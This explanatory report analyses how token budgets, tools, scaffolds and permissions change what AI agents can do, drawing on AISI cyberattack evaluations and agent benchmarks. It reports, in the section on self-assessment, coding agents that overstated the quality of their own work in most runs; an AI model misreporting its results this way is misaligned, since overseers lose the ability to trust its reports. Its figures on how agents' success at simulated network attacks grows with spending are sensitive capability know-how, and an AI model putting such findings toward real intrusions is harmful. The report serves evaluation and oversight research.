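# How inference-time compute and tool access change what AI agents can do, and what this means for oversight

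## What an agent's capability depends on besides the trained model

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or a limit stops it. How well this works depends first on how the developer trained the model, and then on the agent's settings: how much computation the model gets for the task, which outside functions it can call, and what it may do with them. Changing these settings doesn't change the trained model, so two firms can buy access to the same model and end up with systems of very different ability.

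Rules for AI have mostly focused on training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points to the EU's AI Act, which places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). That total does not take into account the settings an agent runs with.

### Tokens and compute

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers measure usage in tokens too. Recent models also write reasoning tokens before they answer. In an example from Google's developer documentation page *Thinking*, a Gemini model is given the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0 to solve, and 886 of the 1,525 tokens in the exchange are reasoning. OpenAI hides the reasoning text from customers but bills them for it as output.

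Training compute is the total computation used to make a model. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation used to run the finished model on a task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) estimates that a model with N parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, uses about 2N FLOP to process one token. It estimates that training the model on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, because each training token also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and uses about another 4N FLOP.

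A run of T tokens then takes about 2NT operations, which is T/(3D) of the training compute, whatever the size of the model. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration, a run of 50 million tokens takes less than two millionths of the compute used in training. The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text, so long runs use more compute than the formula implies.

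One user can therefore multiply the compute behind a task by a thousand and still use far less than training did. But inference across all users adds up, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that Google reported it took 60% of the company's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021. Developers also use inference compute during training, for instance by having one model work at length on problems and training the next on the results. Ord distinguishes this from inference at deployment, and customers can change only the latter.

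### One short run, step by step

An agent's scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model. It sends the model instructions, gives it access to tools, manages its memory and controls when the model runs again. A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit used to build agents on its Claude models, describes a four-turn run in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The scaffold sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a description of each available tool. In the first turn, the model requests a shell command to run the tests, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second, the model requests the contents of the file and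 its tests. In the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it reports that the bug is fixed and requests no further tool, so the loop ends.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, and the application's code or the provider's servers perform the operation. Permissions apply between these two steps, where software can refuse the request. With Anthropic's kit, a deployer can approve file reading in advance, block a tool, require a person to approve each call, or allow only shell commands that begin with a particular word. The run continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

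If the deployer in the same example had limited compute by capping the run at two tool-using turns, the agent would have found the failures but stopped before making the edit to repair them. Anthropic's kit doesn't cap turns or spending unless the deployer sets a limit.

The wording of the scaffold's instructions matters too. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it met difficulties. A script then resumed the run with a reminder of the goal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out, mean scores rose by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Token costs also rose, and the experiments do not separate the benefit of better guidance from that of extra computation.

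### Three ways to spend more compute

An agent can reason for longer before each step. In the auth.ts run, the model might consider several explanations for the failures before editing the file. The agent can also take more steps, such as running a wider set of tests after the repair and continuing if it finds another fault. Unlike longer reasoning, extra steps give the model new results from outside itself. The scaffold can also start ten separate attempts from the original file and keep a version that passes the tests.

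Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use "sequential scaling" to mean extending a single line of work and "parallel scaling" to mean making several independent attempts. Parallel scaling requires a way to choose among the results, such as a majority vote or a scoring program. The software tests serve this purpose in the auth.ts case, but there is no such check for whether a business plan is good.

A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and more steps produce more text, so a long enough run needs a scaffold that condenses or drops older material. The more steps a run has, the more its token count also depends on whether resent text is included. In the loop that Anthropic describes, each new request includes the earlier conversation. If a run has 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the finished transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the scaffold has sent the model about 2.55 million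 tokens in total. A token budget that counts all resent text therefore allows far less work than one of the same size that counts only new text.

### From add-on techniques to a product setting

Computers used extra computation at run time to improve performance long before language models. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue evaluated over 100 million positions a second during play, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the techniques then available for improving language models after their initial training: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning, which is a short round of additional training. It expressed each gain as the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to match it. For example, Toolformer,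 a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken some 20 times the training compute, so Toolformer's factor on those benchmarks was above 20. Most of the techniques had factors above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues relied on other groups' published results and had little confidence in any individual estimate. A factor of 20 on arithmetic questions also doesn't mean that a model is as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute.

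In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against compute. Accuracy rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer questions (inference compute). The compute axes were logarithmic, so each similar gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. On the 2024 exams o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. The older GPT-4o averaged 12%, but not all of o1's lead comes from inference compute, because training had also taught o1 to make use of long reasoning.

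How much a model reasons is now a standard setting in the large providers' products. Anthropic's *Effort*, the guide to this setting for Claude models, lists five levels from low to max. OpenAI offers up to seven, from none to max, depending on the model. Its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a separate "pro" mode, in which the model does more work at any given level. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* lists three levels for that model.

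These levels do not set fixed amounts of compute. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and lowering it reduces both the model's reasoning and the number and length of its tool calls. The same level also produces different amounts of thinking on different models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, while earlier Opus models default to high, so a customer who never set the parameter drops one level when switching to Opus 5.5. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models used a number of thinking tokens instead of levels, and that number was only a soft limit. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced the change to levels.

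Setting a firm limit requires a different parameter, the maximum number of output tokens. If a response reaches this limit, OpenAI's API returns it incomplete, sometimes before the model has produced any visible text. The limit applies to a single response, and an agent makes many, so the scaffold has to enforce any budget for the whole run.

### Who fixes which setting

Four parties have a hand in the settings: the developer that trains the model, the deployer that builds it into a product or process, the user who gives it a task, and the provider of each tool. Their usual division of labour looks like this:

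| Setting | Who usually fixes it | What another party can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Available effort levels, defaults, longest possible response | Developer | The deployer picks a level within the range |
| Effort level, token budget, cap on turns | Deployer | The user, where the product offers a choice |
| Scaffold and list of tools | Deployer, often with a developer's kit | The user, where the product lets people connect their own services |
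| Permissions | Deployer | The user approves or refuses individual actions when the product asks |
| What a tool does once called, and how often it will answer | Tool provider | The deployer can restrict it further |

One company often fills several of these roles. When a Claude agent searches the web with Anthropic's search tool, Anthropic is both developer and tool provider. The searches run in a loop on Anthropic's servers, with an iteration limit that the deployer does not set. Reaching the limit only pauses the work, because the deployer's application can send the conversation back and the model will continue where it left off.

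Training also affects which tools a model uses well. Anthropic has trained Claude on fixed formats for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser, and reports that the model calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same things. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, whoever runs it controls nearly everything listed in the table, including the defaults. How the law divides responsibility among these parties is a separate question.

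### One model under three settings

The following example is hypothetical, uses round figures, and isn't based on any particular model. A company wants help with a security flaw in its web software and runs the same trained model in three ways.

- **Run A:** The model gives a single reply without tools. It sees only the code that an employee pastes in, and the exchange takes a couple of thousand tokens.
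- **Run B:** The model works as an agent with 2.5 million tokens in a closed sandbox, an isolated computer with no connection to anything else. It can start a copy of the software, attack it, repair it and test the repair.
- **Run C:** The agent has 50 million tokens, internet access and stored credentials, meaning passwords or access keys that the company has saved for it. It can look up published attacks, log in to the live system and change it.

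Token budgets on the scale of run B are not unusual. Anthropic recommends its second-highest effort level for tasks that take more than half an hour and have token budgets in the millions. Money is not much of a barrier either. Google charges $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Argon and $0.10 per million tokens of cached input (text that the model has recently processed) until 30 November 2026, after which both prices double. At the introductory prices, run A costs about two cents. Run B costs between 25 cents, if every token is cached input, and $25, if every token is output. The same range for run C is $5 to $500.

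The training compute is the same for all three runs. In run A, a person has to act on the reply before anything happens. A mistake in run B damages a copy that the company can delete, while a mistake in run C can take down the live service or reach other people's systems through the internet. Run C differs from run B in both compute and access, so if it succeeds where run B failed, the company cannot tell from that comparison alone which of the two made the difference.

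## Longer reasoning and longer runs

An evaluator must keep tools and permissions fixed to measure the effect of a larger token budget alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done this on a large scale, and the results differ sharply by type of task. Agents kept solving new simulated cyberattack tasks up to 50 million tokens, but on a set of medical questions they had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens.

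### What the extra tokens do

Small error rates add up over a long task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out a simple model of this, which it takes from Sinha and colleagues. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability ε, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The agent then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n, and the longest task it can complete with probability q has

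n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

steps. An agent that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. If it errs on 0.5%, it has an even chance at 138.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* applies the formula to models that improve through more training, but using more tokens at inference can lower the error rate too. An agent can compare several plans before acting and check each result before building on it. It can also repair mistakes, which the simple model doesn't allow for. Catching and repairing half of all errors has the same effect as halving ε, although the repairs use tokens.

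*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested how well agents recover when their tools change. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of its episodes, each a series of five tasks, at the lowest reasoning level tested and 90% at the highest. Its token use barely changed, apparently because an agent that reasons more wastes fewer actions on failed searches. Claude Sonnet 5 even used more tokens per solved task at low reasoning (13,274) than at medium (9,741) or high (11,652). Each setting had only 20 episodes, so the percentages are rough.

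A larger token budget also lets an agent reach the later steps of a long task. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A run that stops at 10 million tokens counts as a failure even if the model could have carried out every remaining step.

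### Compaction

A run of that length doesn't fit in the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by using compaction. The smallest context window among their models was 200,000 tokens, and when the text of a run passed 130,000, the scaffold had the model summarise the earlier turns and replaced them with the summary. This can happen many times in a run, so the window no longer limits the run's length. The summary leaves things out, though, and an agent may repeat a failed approach if the summary doesn't mention it.

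The budgets in McFadyen and colleagues' study cover input, output and reasoning tokens together, so a long run uses them up quickly. On one software benchmark, they estimated that 50 turns take about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns take about 16 million, or about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns. This is presumably in large part because each turn resends the conversation so far.

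Compaction helps only if the model can use the extra room. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes older agents that lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so larger budgets raised costs but did little to improve results. Since about November 2025, according to AISI, models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical cyber tests. AISI couldn't measure how much of this improvement comes from the scaffold and how much from the model, but different models on the same type of scaffold gained different amounts, which suggests that the model contributes.

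### How AISI measured performance against budget

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model did five runs of every task under each of two conditions, nearly 24,000 runs in total. In one condition the agent was told after each answer whether it was right, and in the other it received only an acknowledgement. The agent could resubmit in both conditions, which alone raises scores. The effort setting stayed high throughout, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so the study measures the effect of longer runs, not of longer reasoning before each step.

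They also reanalysed two sets of earlier AISI results on cyberattacks. One covers ten models, given up to 50 million tokens per run, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system to find a hidden string. The other covers five models, given up to 100 million tokens per run, on The Last Ones.

There was no need to repeat every task at every budget. McFadyen and colleagues let the runs go on for a long time and recorded when each one first reached its best score. If run i has a best score of s_i and first reaches it after κ_i tokens, its score at a budget of t tokens is

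S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The cumulative success curve is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. When answers are either right or wrong, it gives the share of runs that had found a right answer within t tokens. The curve can never fall, because an agent that finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one still gets credit.

The study also needed a way to tell whether a curve was still rising at the cap, the largest budget allowed. It used

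g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain over the last doubling of tokens, restated as percentage points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues called the remaining growth weak when g was below 1 point, meaning that the last doubling had added less than 0.3 points.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

Published tests on these benchmarks use very different budgets. Where only a time or turn limit was reported, McFadyen and colleagues converted it into tokens. The table gives the average rise in score as the budget increases from the top of the usual range to the cap. The last column divides that rise by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget so that the five benchmarks can be compared.

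| Benchmark | Tasks | Top of usual range | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
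| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench and HealthBench show similar gains in the table, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. HealthBench agents got 625 times the usual budget but hardly improved, and their scores levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens.

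The FrontierMath figure should be treated with caution. It comes from 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks. The gain also varied a lot between models, and McFadyen and colleagues note that some of the public problems may have been in the newer models' training data.

AISI's blog post on the same research reports a much larger gain on software tasks, about 25%, though it doesn't specify whether this is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. The post measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the table starts from the top of the usual range. Published tests use 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the gain therefore occurs within the range evaluators already use, and a test at the low end of that range would miss it.

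Newer models generally got more out of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than those of their successors. McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to explain the improvement, and found that later models could solve a larger share of the tasks on all five benchmarks and in the capture-the-flag set. Later models also solved tasks more consistently from one run to the next, except on HealthBench. Token use improved less consistently, with no clear savings on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

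### Cyber tasks up to 50 million tokens

AISI first studied how inference budgets affect agents' performance on cyber tasks in a joint project with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns. Each organisation used its own private tasks. AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In a hypothetical example from AISI's post, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that would take another 100 million.

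Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do these tasks. Runs with the 50 million limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

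One explanation for the steady rise is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared how long tasks take humans with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to complete them, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Tasks that take humans longer generally needed more tokens, though the number varied widely around the trend. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets agents complete more tasks. If the token requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

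Success can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how agents' performance changed over hours of interaction with a working environment, and fitted an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time. The middle of such a curve looks straight, so the two results may describe different parts of the same pattern. METR (2026) also expects performance on most present-day tasks to level off sooner for agents than for humans as spending increases.

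*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scored them with Elo, the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best of ten independent attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating an eleventh, so repeatedly starting afresh and keeping the best result gains 400 points for every tenfold rise in tokens. An agent that can build on its earlier work should beat that rate, and several did at small budgets, but they lost this advantage at larger ones. Their solutions kept improving, but each tenfold rise in tokens added fewer points than the last.

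### From a 2-hour horizon to a 14-hour horizon

An agent's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI estimates that the best models' horizon on its cyber tasks is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

That is 20 times the tokens for 7 times the horizon. If a power law connects the two points, its exponent is ln 7 / ln 20, or about 0.65. Doubling the tokens would then lengthen the horizon by 57%, and doubling the horizon would take 2.9 times the tokens. The token budget per hour of horizon rises from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million.

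Other measurements show a similar pattern. AISI reports that another recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range of budgets, a sixfold increase. Lyptus Research tested GPT-5.3 Codex on a different set of cyber tasks and, according to the news site The Decoder, found that its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 to 10 million tokens. This is a 3.4-fold increase in horizon for a fivefold increase in tokens.

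The 14-hour figure is the least reliable of these. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. The May post used a limit of 2.5 million tokens because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI later estimated horizons for larger budgets by fitting a curve to success rates at each budget, but such a fit has little data on long tasks. For many of the tasks, the human times were also estimated by experts rather than measured.

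*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the time horizon as a way of putting an agent's ability on a scale of human time, and the result depends on the suite of tasks used to measure it. A horizon that is seven times as long doesn't mean the agent is seven times as capable.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the larger budget.

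### Do tokens grow faster than task length?

It would be useful to calculate how many tokens a month-long task would need. AISI gives an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 relating human time to tokens, but it doesn't state which of the two it raises to that power.

In AISI's own examples, a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week of work billions. That is faster growth than if tokens rose as the time a human would take, raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0. At that rate, a one-hour task would use 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. If the one-minute task used 5,000 tokens, the one-hour task would use 90,000 to 300,000, far fewer than the millions in AISI's example.

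If the quantities are swapped, time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 to 1.0, and tokens grow as time to the power 1.0 to 1.4. The one-hour task then takes between 300,000 and 1.7 million tokens. The upper end fits AISI's example, although a 40-hour week still requires only a few hundred million. The swapped version also agrees with *Think Fast* (2026), which measured question difficulty in both human solving time and reasoning tokens. Questions that took humans ten times as long took about 15 times as many tokens.

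*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found the opposite on a well-known set of programming and mathematics puzzles. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number of tokens needed for a right answer grew more slowly than the time the fastest human solvers took. The analysis covered only problems the models already solved fairly reliably. Still, whether token use grows faster or slower than human time seems to depend on the kind of work, and AISI's exponent is not a safe basis for predicting how many tokens agents will need for tasks longer than those it tested.

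*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a 2026 forum post, separates the extra tokens that a longer task needs from the benefit of spending more tokens on the same task. Even a correct exponent would measure only one of these. In a reply, Ord estimated by eye that some models' horizons at first grow as the fifth power of compute or faster, then grow little at high compute. A single exponent between two budgets, such as the 0.65 above, averages over such changes.

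### Where extra tokens add nothing

A larger budget doesn't help an agent that stops early. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model kept submitting the same answer. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended this way and 2% used up their tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs used up their tokens. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning research code, gave one Claude-based agent 12 hours per task, but the agent stopped after 0.8 hours on average. A GPT-5 agent with the same scaffold used 16.1 million tokens per task and succeeded 49% of the time, but the benchmark's data can't show whether the extra tokens caused that success rate.

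*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) also found that agents normally stopped early, across nine combinations of model, scaffold and settings. Token cost had no clear relation to score, and the most expensive combination scored worst, so a high bill isn't evidence of quality. Because the nine combinations differed in many other ways, these results don't show whether a given agent would do better with more tokens.

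Some tasks are too easy for longer reasoning to improve the score. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two software tasks, and the model got full marks every time. On one task, the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

Weak feedback is a more serious limit, because it affects hard tasks too. AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents that received feedback on whether their answers were right gained 15.5 points from the larger budget, compared with 8.3 for agents that didn't. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that extra reasoning helps when it produces different approaches and there is a reliable way to choose between them,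 but may otherwise only multiply mistakes.

An agent's assessment of its own work is a poor substitute for an independent check. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analysed 140 runs in which coding agents built statistical models and reported how good the models were. On one measure, Anthropic's Claude Code was overconfident in 83% of its runs and OpenAI's Codex in about half. There was no sign that overconfidence fell as effort rose.

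### Where longer reasoning makes results worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. They found no harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they built their own tasks. In one, the model has to count two objects in a question full of irrelevant details. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 got the answer wrong more often when they reasoned longer, because they tried to work the details into it. Other tasks contained misleading statistical patterns or long chains of logical constraints. Because the researchers designed the tasks to bring out the problem, their results show that it exists but not how common it is in ordinary use.

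Distraction is a particular concern for agents because they collect a lot of irrelevant text over a long run. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) had models answer each question five times and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. Without distracting material, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on two benchmarks and lower accuracy on two others. When distracting material was added, accuracy fell with length on all four. This comparison doesn't establish that longer reasoning caused the errors, because a model that is already confused may reason for longer.

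*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with the length of reasoning, then falls as the output becomes repetitive. It cites earlier work in which models reached the right answer, changed their minds and followed a longer path to a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar over whole runs. When they scored the agents' last answers instead of their best ones, results fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents kept their correct answers. The drop doesn't appear in the main curves because they are cumulative and can't fall.

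The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared agents using low or no reasoning with agents using high reasoning, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy was the same or lower with more reasoning.

More reasoning can still make newer models perform worse. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer-use tasks that involve conflicts between agents. Raising reasoning effort from low to high helped five models, made no significant difference to four and harmed Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate dropped from 13.5% to 3.0%. The model fell into repetitive loops and hit the 20-step limit in 92% of its failed attempts. A higher limit might have made the drop smaller, but a deployer who caps steps and raises effort could have the same problem.

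Comparing different models on the same test gives a misleading picture of how longer reasoning affects scores. Models that used more reasoning tokens tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.7, even though more effort helped half of them. Weaker models may need more tokens to make progress.

An average gain can also hide losses on particular tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents usually solved more tasks at higher effort but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. Some of these failures are probably due to chance. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time at low effort and 80% at high, running it once at each level will produce a success at low effort and a failure at high effort 14% of the time, even though high effort is the better choice.

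## Repeated attempts, search and several agents at once

An agent can also use extra compute to attempt a task several times. With 50 million tokens, it can make one long run, or ten runs of 5 million that each start from scratch. The ten runs can happen in parallel, so they take only as long as the slowest one, but they can't build on each other's work.

### The chance that one of k attempts succeeds

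Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 5%, this gives a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 64% in 20 and 92% in 50. An agent that stops at its first success needs 20 attempts on average. At p = 0.1%, reaching a 50% chance takes 693 attempts.

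The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and a success is useful only if someone can recognise it. Attempts aren't independent when one spoils the next, for example when a failed login locks the account. More often, the formula fails because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent might average 5% per attempt across a set of tasks because it has a 10% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. Twenty attempts at each task would then solve 44% of the set, instead of the 64% the formula predicts. Fifty would solve just under 50% instead of 92%, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. The average score from single attempts therefore isn't enough to predict the score from many.

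### Checkers, votes and search

In best-of-n selection, the agent makes n attempts and a checker picks one. A perfect checker finds a success whenever there is one, so the formula applies directly. An imperfect checker sets a ceiling. If it accepts every right result and also a share f of the wrong ones, the proportion of accepted results that are right is

p / [p + (1 − p)f].

Suppose 5% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 51% of the answers it accepts are correct. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts an answer, but that answer is still wrong about half the time. If the checker accepts only 1% of wrong attempts, the proportion of accepted answers that are correct rises to 84%, so improving the checker can help more than adding attempts.

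A majority vote needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Voting therefore suits an agent that is already right most of the time, as o1 was on the AIME exam. If an agent is right only 5% of the time, the vote will usually pick a wrong answer.

Tree search applies the checker to unfinished work. The agent tries several next steps, drops those that score poorly and continues from the best. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe tree-of-thought, a version of this for language models, as a hybrid of sequential and parallel scaling. They trace the split between proposing and scoring to AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, which used one neural network to propose moves and another to score the resulting positions. AlphaGo evaluated orders of magnitude fewer positions than the chess program Deep Blue had, although Go has far more possible games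 than chess.

A small calculation shows why checking each step helps so much. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 75% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 5.6% of the time, and three independent attempts give a 16% chance of at least one success. If a reliable checker instead inspects every step and the agent has up to three tries at each, the agent gets past a given step 98.4% of the time and finishes the task 85% of the time. Both methods take at most 30 steps, not counting the checking.

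However, reliable checkers of partial work are rare. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that checkers trained for language models often overfit, doing well on their training examples but poorly on new ones, and take a lot of compute to run. For many earlier uses of language models, checking an answer was also about as hard as producing it. Programs and formal proofs are easier to check because a computer can test them.

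### Failures that repeat

Formal proofs are a good way to test whether repeated attempts are independent, because there is almost no doubt about which attempts succeeded. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked agents to prove advanced theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. They ran two models three times each on the same 72 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43, 44 and 43 problems in its three runs, and 45 different problems across the three. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 38, 36 and 38, and 39 different problems in total.

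Sol's three runs had the same outcome on 69 of the 72 problems, as did Gemini's. If Sol had had the same 60% chance of solving every problem, three independent runs would have had the same outcome on only about 20 problems, and together they would have solved about 67. When either model failed a problem once, it nearly always failed it again.

Part of the reason is that each run already contained many attempts. The agents could test a proof, read the error message and revise, spending up to $200 per problem, so one unlucky guess didn't usually make a run fail. The runs were also similar. Sol solved 42 problems in all three runs, and on 38 of them it followed the same broad mathematical route each time.

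Switching models also added little. On the full set of 341 problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 281, and all nine models that Arnal and colleagues tested together solved 282.

Three runs are too few to rule out rare successes. An agent with a 3% chance of solving a problem will fail all three runs 91% of the time, but 50 independent attempts would give it a 78% chance of at least one proof. At the study's spending limit, those 50 attempts could cost up to $10,000. The AutoformBench result shows that a handful of repeats adds little on these problems, but an attacker or company willing to pay for hundreds might do better.

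### Submitting again within a run

An agent can also keep its notes after submitting an answer and try again without starting afresh. McFadyen and colleagues let agents resubmit up to 999 times and measured how much the score rose from the first submission to the best cumulative result. The gain was 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, about 10 on TerminalBench, about 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

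The Humanity's Last Exam figure combines results from two groups of agents. Those that were told after each submission whether it was right gained 25.2 points, while those that received only an acknowledgement gained 9.3. (The 15.5 and 8.3 points in the previous section instead measure the gain from a larger token budget.) Feedback also raised the gain on SWE-Bench Pro from 12.7 to 16.0 points. On the other three benchmarks, it made no statistically significant difference to whether agents eventually succeeded.

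Humanity's Last Exam has short answers that an agent can replace quickly, and the agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of their gain. An agent that is told its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. This feedback comes from an answer key, which a user with an open research question doesn't have. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic mainly where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

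Even with feedback, the submissions were far from independent. The reported gains imply that about 24% of first submissions on Humanity's Last Exam were right. Thirteen independent tries, each with a 24% chance of being right, would solve 97% of the questions, but the agents solved about 50%. In 46% of runs, they kept submitting equivalent answers until the software stopped them.

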